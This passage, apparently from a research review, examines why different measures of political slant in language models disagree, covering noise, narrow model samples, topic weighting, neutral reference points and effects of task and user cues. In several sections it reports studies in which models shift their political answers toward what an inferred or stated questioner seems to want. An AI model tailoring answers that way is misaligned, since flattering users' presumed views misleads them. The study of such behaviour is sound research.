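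Text-based measures and readers' ratings also vary by topic. In the reader study, readers saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* reports that Gemini 2.5, which readers found least biased, had no perceived slant on 21 topics, a left-leaning slant on 6 and a right-leaning slant on 3.

No study here compares the full pattern across topics for the same models, but the exceptions to the left lean overlap somewhat.

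| Study | Measure | Left lean | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motoki and colleagues | GPT-4's essays | 13 of 19 themes | Closer to the right on 4 themes, including US military supremacy and American superiority; 2 ties |
| Barmettler | Swiss questionnaire, 66 models | 9 of 13 policy areas | No clear lean on security, foreign policy, ethics, or democracy and media |

Security and foreign affairs are exceptions to the left lean in both. Ceron and colleagues also found right-leaning answers on law and order. The left lean may therefore be weaker on security issues under either kind of measure. This is only suggestive, because the studies used different models and countries, and finding no clear left lean is not the same as finding a right lean.

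Motoki and colleagues' data would allow a better test. Their essay themes come from the same questions GPT-4 answered in the quiz, so a researcher could check whether the questions with the most left-leaning answers also produced the most left-leaning essays. That would show whether quiz answers can be used to predict which subjects a user should be careful about, which a comparison of two averages can't show.

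Macmillan-Scott and colleagues come closest to testing whether the measures agree about the same models. They found a correlation of 0.58 between multiple-choice and free-text answers to matched questions. A model that takes the liberal side of a question in one format therefore tends to do so in the other, but the two formats might still rank the models' overall positions differently.

The correlation is probably higher than it would be for neutral questions, because the loaded wording pushed answers in the same direction in both formats. This creates some agreement even if a model's default positions in the two formats are unrelated. The researchers asked neutral questions from national election surveys only as multiple choice. Asking them in free text as well would give an estimate less affected by wording.

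Two models may choose different answers on a topic but write about it in similar ways. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) analysed 156,000 responses to the Political Compass from six models and found that the arguments in their written explanations had more in common than the options they chose. For example, one model might agree that the rich pay too much tax and another might disagree, while both mention fairness and the cost of public services.

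These two models would score as opposites on a questionnaire but might score as nearly identical on a measure of framing. Both results could be correct. Models can share arguments and still reach different conclusions, but a user who reads the full answers may see less difference between them than their questionnaire scores suggest.

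## When do the measures themselves cause disagreement?

Two measures can disagree about a model even when both work as intended and the model behaves consistently. Random noise or a narrow range of models can hide a real relationship between the measures. The measures may also cover different mixes of topics, use different zero points or capture different aspects of political writing.

### Noise

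Low reliability can make two measures look less related than they are. Suppose a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, an essay score has a reliability of 0.6, and the true correlation between them is 0.8. The observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.6) = 0.52. Doubling the number of questions and essays would raise the reliabilities to about 0.82 and 0.75, and the observed correlation to about 0.63. Adding more of both would bring it closer to 0.8.

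Researchers can also run this calculation in reverse to estimate the true correlation. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave models a questionnaire about their own habits and had 151 people rate their answers to ordinary requests. For verbosity, the questionnaire and the ratings correlated at 0.40. The ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, and correcting for noise raised the correlation to 0.71. For caution, which had the most reliable ratings, the correlation was −0.14 before the correction and −0.18 after. Noise might therefore explain much of the disagreement between the questionnaire and the ratings for verbosity, but not for caution.

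The correction also increases uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for verbosity ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Dividing both ends by √0.31 gives about −0.32 to 1.26, which includes zero and impossible values above 1.

Choosing which kind of reliability to use is also difficult. Contreras's questionnaire scores hardly changed between repeated runs, with correlations of at least 0.965. But the models' rankings on direct questions about a habit were unrelated to their rankings on questions that described a scenario. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found moderate reliability overall on tests of sexism, racism and morality, but models had trouble giving consistent answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

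Making a model's output less random doesn't solve the problem of noisy measurements. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, the larger models' total variability stayed roughly the same, because less random answers were more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. A researcher who only repeats one prompt will overestimate reliability and correct too little for noise, and the remaining noise will look like real disagreement between the measures.

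### A narrow range of models

A correlation also depends on how much the models differ from one another. Suppose two measures correlate at r = 0.8 across models from far left to far right, and a researcher then tests a group with only u = 0.3 times the original spread on one measure. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, the new correlation is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²) = 0.24 / √0.418 = 0.37

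The measures are just as accurate as before, but the differences between models are now small compared with the scatter.

Adding deliberately slanted models raises the correlation again. For example, the narrow group might have 20 models and gain one on the left and one on the right, each two of the original standard deviations from the average. This would raise the expected correlation to about 0.66, but the measures would be no better at ranking the other 20.

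Current models score close together. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, five of the six models scored within 0.13 points of one another on the Political Compass items, and Llama 4 Maverick was the only outlier. Any correlation between these scores and another measure would depend heavily on that one model.

Comparing a narrow range of models lowers reliability too. Suppose 90% of the variance in scores across a wide range of models is real and 10% is noise, giving a reliability of 0.9. If the spread of the models' true positions shrinks to 0.3 times its size, the real variance falls from 0.9 to 0.081 (0.9 × 0.3²) while the noise stays at 0.1, so reliability drops to 0.081 / 0.181, or about 0.45. Researchers therefore need to estimate reliability on the models they want to compare.

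### Different mixes of topics

Suppose a model has a slant of −0.4 on welfare and +0.2 on policing. Its average would be −0.28 on a questionnaire with 80% of its items on welfare and 20% on policing, but −0.04 in essays that were 40% about welfare and 60% about policing. A second model with a slant of −0.2 on both topics would score −0.2 either way. The first model would therefore be further left than the second on the questionnaire but closer to the centre in the essays.

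Real differences between topics can be large. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used three existing reward models, which score text and help to train chatbots, to score matched pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. In their regression results, right-leaning statements scored about 0.13 points higher than left-leaning ones on taxation but 1.37 points lower on climate change. A test with equal numbers of statements on the two topics would show a clear left lean (−0.62), while one with nine tax statements for every climate statement would show almost none (−0.02).

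Every way of choosing topics gives some more weight than others. The makers of voting advice questionnaires select statements by hand, and *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* argues that parliamentary motions give broader coverage. But those motions also depend on what members and the government choose to propose. The Political Compass has changed little since 2001, so it may omit newer controversies. IssueBench weights all its issues equally, so an issue that few users ask about counts as much as a popular one.

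To estimate the slant that users see, researchers should weight topics by how often users ask about them. To compare two measures, they should score each topic separately and apply the same weights to both.

### Different zero points

The same text can be left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning, depending on the reference point. In an invented example, a news summary has a position of −0.2 on a fixed left-right scale.

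| Neutral reference | Position of reference | Slant of summary |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint between the two parties | 0 | −0.2 (left) |
| Median citizen | −0.2 | 0 (neutral) |
| Source article | −0.5 | +0.3 (right) |
| Equal treatment of both sides | None | Needs a second text to compare |

Switching the reference from the party midpoint to the median citizen shifts every model's score by the same amount, so the models stay in the same order. Using a source article as the reference can change the order because articles differ in position. So can testing for equal treatment, which compares a model's responses to requests from opposite sides.

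None of these references is neutral by definition. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* points out that the questionnaire literature offers no argument that a test's zero point or the distribution of public opinion is neutral. It instead looks for the response with "maximum equal approval". It first excludes any response if another gets more approval from one side and no less from the other, then chooses the remaining response with the smallest approval gap between the sides.

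Suppose one response gets 50% approval from each side, a second gets 70% from each, and a third gets 80% from the left and 60% from the right. The rule chooses the second. A measure of slant alone would rate the first two the same, even though the first, which might be a polite refusal, pleases both sides less.

### Accurate claims that one party stresses

The choice of zero point is most contentious when a text resembles one party's language because it reports an accurate claim. Human activity is the main cause of recent global warming, and Democrats stress this more than Republicans do. There is also good evidence that rent control reduces the supply of rental housing, which Republicans are more likely to stress. Either claim could move an essay's score on a text-based measure towards the party that stresses it. A questionnaire that asked only about policy preferences would miss both claims,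 so a model could look centrist on the questionnaire and partisan in its essays.

Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues argue in a *Nature* study of social media that unequal results don't prove unequal treatment (MIT Sloan, 2024). Supporters of Donald Trump were 4.4 times as likely as supporters of Joe Biden to have their Twitter accounts suspended, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*. But they also shared more links to untrustworthy sites, even when the sites were rated by Republican-only panels.

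*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (2025) found a similar gap without relying on professional fact-checkers. A post on X counted as misleading only if a diverse group of users agreed that it was, and users flagged 2.3 times as many Republican posts as Democratic ones. A chatbot that avoided false claims would repeat fewer claims from whichever side made more false ones, and might score as slanted towards the other side.

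Fulay and colleagues tested the link between truthfulness and political lean more directly. They trained reward models of three sizes to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets of science questions, Wikipedia facts and other general knowledge. They had removed the small amount of political content they found in these datasets. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the models scored left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones.

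Training for truthfulness may produce an unintended left lean, but this doesn't show that left-wing statements are more accurate. Many political statements express preferences, which are neither true nor false. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have made one side's statements more convincing. The trained models preferred the right-leaning statements on taxation and the death penalty.

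The opposing argument is that expert findings can themselves be slanted. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) predicted economists' politics from phrases in their academic articles. They found that economists' politics were related to their estimates of how strongly high earners' taxable income responds to taxes. They report that the most left-wing economists' estimate implied an optimal top tax rate of 84%, while the most right-wing economists' implied 58%. A chatbot could cite either estimate accurately and still sound partisan.

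*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reported a similar pattern among 71 teams that used the same data to study immigration. This is weaker evidence, because *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (Auspurg and Brüderl) found that the result depended on a coding error that effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams.

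Accuracy does not seem to explain the whole lean, because the lean also appears when models make things up. In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had four models answer questions about news articles and identified the sentences that the articles did not support. A classifier labelled 67.5% of these unsupported sentences left-leaning. In answers about right-leaning articles, it labelled 63.2% of them left-leaning.

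This is only weak evidence against the accuracy explanation. A sentence that the article doesn't support may still be true. The classifier, which had an F1 score of 0.74, had to label every sentence left or right, and it may simply label most sentences left. Running it on sentences that the articles did support would help test this. The models were also small and are now old.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that training models to be helpful, honest and harmless favours principles that people associate with the left. Even if this is why models lean left, it doesn't make their text neutral between the parties.

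People who disagree about whether accuracy explains a model's lean can still accept the same slant score, because the score doesn't measure accuracy. Researchers should therefore score accuracy separately and distinguish factual questions from questions about values. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, for example, asks about support for carbon taxes, not about whether the climate is changing. The accuracy explanation would be much more convincing if a model's lean disappeared on questions about values.

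### Different things to measure

Two measures may have little noise, cover the same topics and share a zero point, yet still disagree because they measure different things. A model's vocabulary, framing, stance and questionnaire answers need not reflect a single trait. If the true correlation between models' vocabulary and stance is 0.3, collecting more essays will not raise the observed correlation much above 0.3. If noise were the only cause of disagreement, more essays would keep raising the correlation towards 1.

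The strength of a model's opinions can change much more than their direction. *Navigating the digital spectrum* tested Gemma 3 27B with and without an instruction to answer as a centrist. The instruction reduced the share of economic items on which the model chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" from 61% to 21%, but it reduced the share of left-leaning answers only from 71% to 64%. A measure that recorded only which side the model took would have missed most of the change.

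*NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, scores neutrality and political lean separately. Its standards for neutrality depend on whether the prompt is, for example, factual, loaded or open-ended. It rates lean as left, right or no clear lean. A response that gives the model's opinion when the user asked for facts might fail on neutrality without leaning either way.

A questionnaire may also measure something different in a model than in a person. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls this a problem of construct equivalence. When a person chooses "agree", the answer usually reflects an opinion that also affects what they say elsewhere, but researchers can't assume this about a model.

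### Separating the trait from the method

Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. In one of their examples, schoolchildren rated one another on several traits. Their ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seemed to reflect the method more than the trait, perhaps because the children gave high ratings on every trait to classmates they liked.

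Campbell and Fiske's solution was to measure several traits with several methods and compare all the correlations. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) recommends the same approach for measures of bias in language models. A study of political slant could use:

- **Topics:** taxes and welfare, immigration, policing, and climate policy. The lean on each topic is a separate trait.
- **Methods:** a questionnaire with reversed items, a partisan phrase score, the stance of essays as rated by an LLM judge, and the slant of news summaries compared with their sources.
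- **Models:** at least 40 conversational models from as many developers as possible, without base models or deliberately slanted ones.
- **Repeated runs:** two sets of runs for each combination of topic and method, with different wordings in each set.

Each model would get 16 scores, one for each combination of topic and method, which would give 120 correlations between pairs of scores. The table shows what the average correlations might look like if the scores mainly reflected one general lean, a separate lean on each topic, or the method.

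| Scores compared | General lean | Separate lean on each topic | Method effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same topic and method, repeated | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Same topic, different methods | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Different topics, same method | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Different topics and methods | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The numbers are invented. In each column, the main cause accounts for 60% of the variation in scores, the other two causes for 10% each, and noise for 20%. The correlation between two scores is the sum of the shares of the causes they have in common. Questionnaire scores on immigration and taxes, for example, share the general lean and the method, so when method is the main cause, they correlate at 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7.

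If different methods measure a common trait, their scores on the same topic should correlate highly. If scores also correlated highly when both the topic and the method differed, the trait would be a general left-right lean. A method effect would produce high correlations between topics measured by the same method, but low correlations between methods even on the same topic.

Campbell and Fiske wanted different measures of one trait to correlate more strongly than measures of different traits that used the same method. With a general political lean, the measures would fail this test, because both correlations in the table are 0.7. They wouldn't be invalid for that reason, since the topics would then be parts of one trait.

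Most existing evidence covers only part of the table. If a questionnaire gives similar results across topics, the cause might be a general lean or a method effect. Sakhawat and colleagues found strong agreement between three web quizzes, but all three used the same format, so this agreement could also have either cause.

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) used Campbell and Fiske's design, but both of its methods were questionnaires. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes comparing direct questions, paraphrases and translations. Campbell and Fiske described reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. By that standard, comparing a questionnaire with essays tests validity better than comparing paraphrases, which is closer to a test of reliability.

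The number of models limits the precision of the results. With 40 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.7 runs from about 0.50 to 0.83, and for a correlation of 0.2 from −0.12 to 0.48. A researcher with 20 models could easily confuse the two. Models from the same developer are also likely to resemble one another, so the researcher should repeat the analysis, leaving out one developer at a time, as Contreras did.

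More elaborate statistics may not help. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain that the standard model for separating traits from methods often fails to produce a usable solution, even on data simulated to fit it. They recommend measuring each combination of trait and method in several ways, correcting for measurement error and then comparing the correlations directly. Their example used 18,047 people, many more than there are chatbots available to test.

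The design also can't determine where zero should be, because it relies on correlations. A researcher would still have to choose a neutral reference and defend the choice.

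## When does model behaviour cause disagreement?

A questionnaire and a set of essays can also give different results because the model behaves differently when a user asks for its view than when a user asks for a piece of writing. Better measurement wouldn't remove this difference. It has several possible causes, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Withheld opinions

AI companies train chatbots not to volunteer political opinions. Anthropic wants Claude to discuss different perspectives on subjects such as abortion and gun control "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gave political neutrality as an example of a default that users and developers can override. OpenAI has since revised the document, but models should still approach questions objectively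 under the October 2026 version, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users can explicitly request a particular perspective, but the model should not infer one from what they seem to want to hear. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models don't yet fully follow the new guidance.

A model that followed such guidance would decline to pick a side on a questionnaire, or choose the neutral option if there was one. It could still write a slanted essay on the inheritance tax, because an essay has to include some arguments and leave out others. If withheld opinions explain the disagreement between measures, we should expect models to often avoid answering direct questions, and to show more slant in their writing than in their direct answers.

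The evidence for avoidance is strong, at least for older models. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, 2025) measured avoidance separately from political lean. They gave 105 political statements to GPT-3.5, a small Llama model, and versions of each that they had trained to be liberal or conservative. Each model responded to each statement 105 times in its own words. Another language model then sorted the responses into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

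Their method comes from item response theory, which test designers use to estimate a person's ability and a question's difficulty together. The first stage estimates the probability that a model avoids a statement:

P(avoids) = e^(a(θ − b)) / (1 + e^(a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's general tendency to avoid political statements, b is the value of θ at which a model would avoid this statement half the time, and a is how sharply the statement separates avoidant models from others. (The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would produce impossible probabilities.) If a = 1.5 and b = 1, a model with θ = 0 would avoid the statement 18% of the time, and a model with θ = 2 would avoid it 82% of the time. The second stage estimates left-right lean from only the remaining responses.

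GPT-3.5 avoided taking a side in 92.55% of its responses and the Llama model in 55.02%. The liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 did so in under 2%, so a small amount of further training can remove this avoidance almost completely. In the second stage, both original models scored between their liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary chatbots are less biased than earlier studies suggested.

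The data don't support so strong a conclusion. Only about 820 of GPT-3.5's 11,025 responses reached the second stage, and they probably came from the statements it treated as least contentious. The scale also had no category for a balanced answer, so a response that discussed both sides presumably counted as avoidance. Such a response can still favour one side, and Röttger and colleagues read some answers that did so without choosing an option.

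The evidence that writing leans further than direct answers is much weaker. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) tested GPT 5.4 mini on six topics with requests for information, an opinion or help with writing. Some prompts used templates like those in IssueBench. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the others, using real users' messages as examples, and human raters found its prompts about as realistic as real messages. Three LLM judges scored the responses. The table shows the average scores on climate change, where −2 means fully in favour of urgent action and +2 means fully in favour of a more moderate response.

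| Request | Neutral user, template | Neutral user, realistic prompt | User favours urgency, realistic prompt | User favours moderation, realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | −1.63 | −0.39 | −0.78 | −0.02 |
| Opinion | −1.03 | −0.30 | −1.04 | −0.14 |
| Writing | −1.56 | −0.06 | −1.98 | +1.00 |

With the templates, the model's writing leaned further than its opinions, as the withheld-opinion explanation predicts. With the realistic prompts, its writing was almost neutral and leaned slightly less than its opinions. The realistic prompts produced the same pattern on the war in Ukraine, where the model's opinions leaned 0.26 towards Ukraine and its writing leaned 0.02.

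The lean seems to have come from the templates. Their neutral wording for climate change was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which assumes that some response is appropriate. Across all topics and tasks, neutral templates produced scores 0.48 points from zero on average, compared with 0.07 for neutral realistic prompts. This is reason to doubt some of the slant that IssueBench found in older models, although Chalkidis tested only two models and wrote new wording for the six topics.

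Models also differ in how neutral they are when they write. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write about 107 policy proposals before the 2026 Swedish election, using 77 IssueBench templates translated into Swedish. Only 0.9% of the responses were refusals. For OpenAI's model, most texts were balanced on 77 of the proposals, compared with 9 for Grok 4.3. On 50 proposals, most of Grok's texts had no opposing arguments. Withheld opinions are therefore unlikely to explain a gap between surveys and essays in OpenAI's current models, but they could explain one in a model that avoids direct questions and writes one-sided essays.

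### Principles and cases

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which economists infer from people's choices. A shopper may say that animal welfare matters more than price and then buy the cheapest eggs. An answer to a questionnaire item about a general principle resembles a stated preference, while a decision about a particular policy resembles a revealed one.

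Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, looked for the same gap in language models. They wrote 23 general questions about subjects such as risk, fairness and morality, and asked each in ten wordings. They then gave the models concrete cases with two options. One general question asked whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. In a related case, a nurse walked into a room and the model had to choose "she" or "he". The simplest measure of the gap is

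deviation = |share of cases decided by the principle − share of general answers endorsing it|

If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten wordings but follows it in half the cases, the deviation is |0.5 − 0.9| = 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1's deviation was 1, a complete reversal.

Some of these deviations aren't inconsistencies. One general question was whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, and in the matching case the model had to choose a partner as a man called Peter. A model can answer that most people prefer looks and still have Peter choose the richer woman without contradicting itself. In the nurse example, neither option avoids gender, so even a model that followed the principle would have to guess.

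Forced choice is a more general problem. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) studies its effect on 24 models. For each model, it ranks 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by how often the model preferred them in pairwise comparisons. It then ranks them again based on the model's choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas, and calculates the rank correlation between the two rankings.

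When models had to choose in both the direct comparisons and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two varied widely from model to model. It rose for most models when they could answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the direct comparisons only. For the largest version of Llama 3.1, it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. A model with no real preference between two values still has to pick one under forced choice, and these arbitrary picks obscure the preferences it does have.

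When the models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation between their stated values and their choices fell to around zero or below for many of them. This doesn't show that the two conflicted, because the rankings ignored neutral answers and the study excluded only models that were neutral more than 99% of the time. A model that was neutral on 98% of the dilemmas would have had only 60 decisions from which to rank 16 values, so noise could easily have hidden a real relationship.

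Studies that compare political questionnaires with essays usually make the model take a side in the questionnaire but let it stay neutral in the essay. Mahajan and colleagues didn't test this combination, but their results suggest that it would give low correlations. Forcing a choice adds arbitrary answers to the questionnaire, and balanced essays contain little information about which side a model favours. Allowing "no view" on the questionnaire would probably improve agreement, but only on issues where the model has a clear position.

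The Swiss finding that models leaned left on a questionnaire but were centrist on referendums looks like a political version of the gap between principles and cases. Essays are harder to classify. A shopper who buys cheap eggs saves money at the expense of the hens, but a model makes no such trade-off when it writes an essay with either slant, so the essay may not reveal a preference any more than a questionnaire answer does.

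### Cues from the user

Researchers usually give a model a questionnaire in neutral language and say nothing about themselves, whereas real users often reveal their politics through their wording, their assumptions or earlier conversations.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested such cues on ten models, with ten topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. The reversal rates given earlier for swapping contested terms (16.9% for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones) are averages across two formats that gave quite different results.

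| Models | Reversals in multiple choice | Reversals in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% |

The free-text figure for open-weight models is uncertain, because it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which LLM judge scored the answers.

Loaded claims had the opposite pattern. For example, one prompt might mention immigrants' contribution to economic growth and another the pressure on public services. For the open-weight models, opposing claims moved the average free-text answer by 1.02 to 2.21 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.37 to 1.26 points in multiple choice. Eight of the ten models moved further in free text. Part of the difference probably arises because the two formats involve different tasks, as noted earlier.

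The same cue can affect a model's questionnaire answers and its essays by different amounts. Suppose a model would score the same on both with neutral wording. If a researcher mentions the pressure on public services in both prompts, and this moves the questionnaire score by 0.3 points and the essay score by 0.9 in the same direction, the two measures will disagree by 0.6 points.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also gave nine of the models short biographies of 2,700 invented users before asking them multiple-choice questions, and eight answered often enough for their answers to be analysed. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and up to 1.48 for the open-weight models. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

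*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, by Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel, is the strongest challenge to the idea that models have a fixed lean. They gave six models the 500 items from Pew surveys on which Democrats and Republicans differed most. When the models had no information about the person asking, their answers were closer to Democrats' on 70% to 77% of the items. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to between 14% and 43%. A prompt presenting the asker as a progressive Democrat raised it only to between 85% and 93%. On a measure of distance from each party's answers, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left.

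Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the usual left lean partly reflects who the model infers is asking. When asked to describe the likely questioner, models described a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time. When asked, on 30 items, which answer the questioner wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive questioner and 19% for a conservative one.

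A simpler explanation for the 75% is that a model that treats the Democratic answer as correct might name it as the one the questioner wants for that reason alone. The study's check also counts against the idea that academic questioners produce much of the lean. When the prompt described a retiree or an "ordinary American" filling in a survey, answers moved right only about 7% as far as they did for the conservative Republican. If the lean came mainly from tailoring answers to a researcher, replacing the researcher with a retiree should have made a bigger difference.

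The phrase "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" is also ambiguous, because a model could read it as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift. Even so, a user who mentions being conservative can get very different answers from those a model gives in a standard test.

Chalkidis found almost the opposite asymmetry in free text. With realistic prompts asking for information or an opinion, GPT 5.4 mini's answers moved 0.78 to 0.92 points towards the side of users who favoured immigration, but stayed close to neutral for users who wanted less of it. The starting points may explain the conflict. The models in the questionnaire study already gave mostly Democratic answers, so they had less room to move left, while GPT 5.4 mini's free-text answers on immigration started at almost exactly zero. Chalkidis's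 users also implied their views through the question instead of announcing a party.

Cues can change vocabulary as well as stance. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) told ChatGPT a user's opinions on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, either through its settings or through earlier conversations that it saved to memory. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. Answers to the Republican-leaning user contained "economy" and "local" more often, while answers to the Democratic-leaning user contained "democracy" and "global" more often. The study was small, but it shows how one model could get different phrase-count scores depending on the accounts researchers use.

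### Conventions of the task

An op-ed takes a side, a briefing usually describes the options, and a list of recommendations proposes changes. A model that follows these conventions will produce texts with different slants even if the model itself stays the same.

Suppose a model's op-eds average −0.8 on a left-right scale and its briefings average 0. A study with 75% op-eds would put the model at −0.6, and one with 25% would put it at −0.2. Op-eds are one-sided by convention, but that doesn't explain why the model's op-eds take the left-wing side. If a neutral request for an op-ed nearly always produces a left-wing one, that is still evidence of a lean.

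In the Swedish study, Grok 4.3's stance on a single issue varied across writing tasks. It wrote about whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, once for each of the 77 templates. Twelve texts were in favour, 37 were against, 25 were balanced and 3 were refusals. The randomness setting was zero, so the template probably caused most of the variation. The average was −0.46 on a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), which describes few of the individual texts well. Bruinsma and colleagues haven't yet analysed which kinds of text produced which stance, or finished checking their LLM judge against human labels.

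The wording of a prompt can also lead a model to agree with a proposal. The paper's example of a neutral prompt is "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which specifies a side. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals are politically opposed. The proposal in the prompt seems to have influenced their writing more than any consistent view of gender policy did.

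Requests for policy reform have a similar effect. Rozado asked models how the United States could "refine its policies" on each topic, so a text defending the current law would not have answered the question. On gun policy, new restrictions may be easier to suggest than repeals of old ones. On taxes, a model could as easily suggest cuts as increases. The request may therefore push the score left on some topics and right on others.

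A yes-or-no vote lets a model choose the status quo. Barmettler found two models that voted no in 83% to 94% of Swiss referendums, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. If asked for reforms instead, those models would probably propose some. They would then appear to favour reform in one study and the status quo in another, and neither result would be strong evidence of a left or right slant.

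### One lean or many?

These results may mean that a model has one lean, which each measure captures with some error, or that its lean exists only relative to a particular task and user.

The main evidence for a single lean is that most studies using neutral prompts find a left lean, whether they use questionnaires, policy recommendations or human readers. Some differences between models also persist when a proposal is reworded. In the Swedish study, Grok was more opposed than the other models to a third legal gender and more in favour of repealing the Gender Recognition Act. It took the more conservative position both times, although that meant opposing one proposal and supporting the other.

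A model could have a single lean even if its scores shift with the task or the user. If every model moved 0.5 points to the right for conservative users, the models would stay in the same order, and a researcher could subtract the 0.5. The single-lean interpretation is harder to defend when the order changes. The table shows four models' average scores on the Political Compass items in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, from −2 (left) to +2 (right).

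| Model | No information about the questioner | Conservative Republican questioner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.31 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.26 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| GPT-5 | −1.07 | +0.47 |

DeepSeek-R1 was slightly to the left of GPT-4o when the questioner was anonymous, but 1.23 points to its right when the questioner was a conservative Republican, so a single score per model cannot describe both cases. Across all six models, those furthest left by default tended to move furthest right on the Pew items, with a correlation of 0.80. This pattern may not be general, because with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.98.

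The task-relative interpretation fits these results better, but its strongest form, that a model's lean depends entirely on the task and user, is also wrong. If it were right, a model's answers in one format would not help predict its answers in another, but the multiple-choice and free-text answers that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared were moderately correlated. The loaded wording probably explains some of that correlation.

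The most defensible view is that many models have a left-leaning default, which a change of task or user can weaken, remove or reverse. Models with almost the same default can differ greatly in how easily such a change shifts it. It is still unclear how well a model's rank under one combination of task and user predicts its rank under another. Chalkidis varied task and user together, but tested only two models, which is too few to tell.
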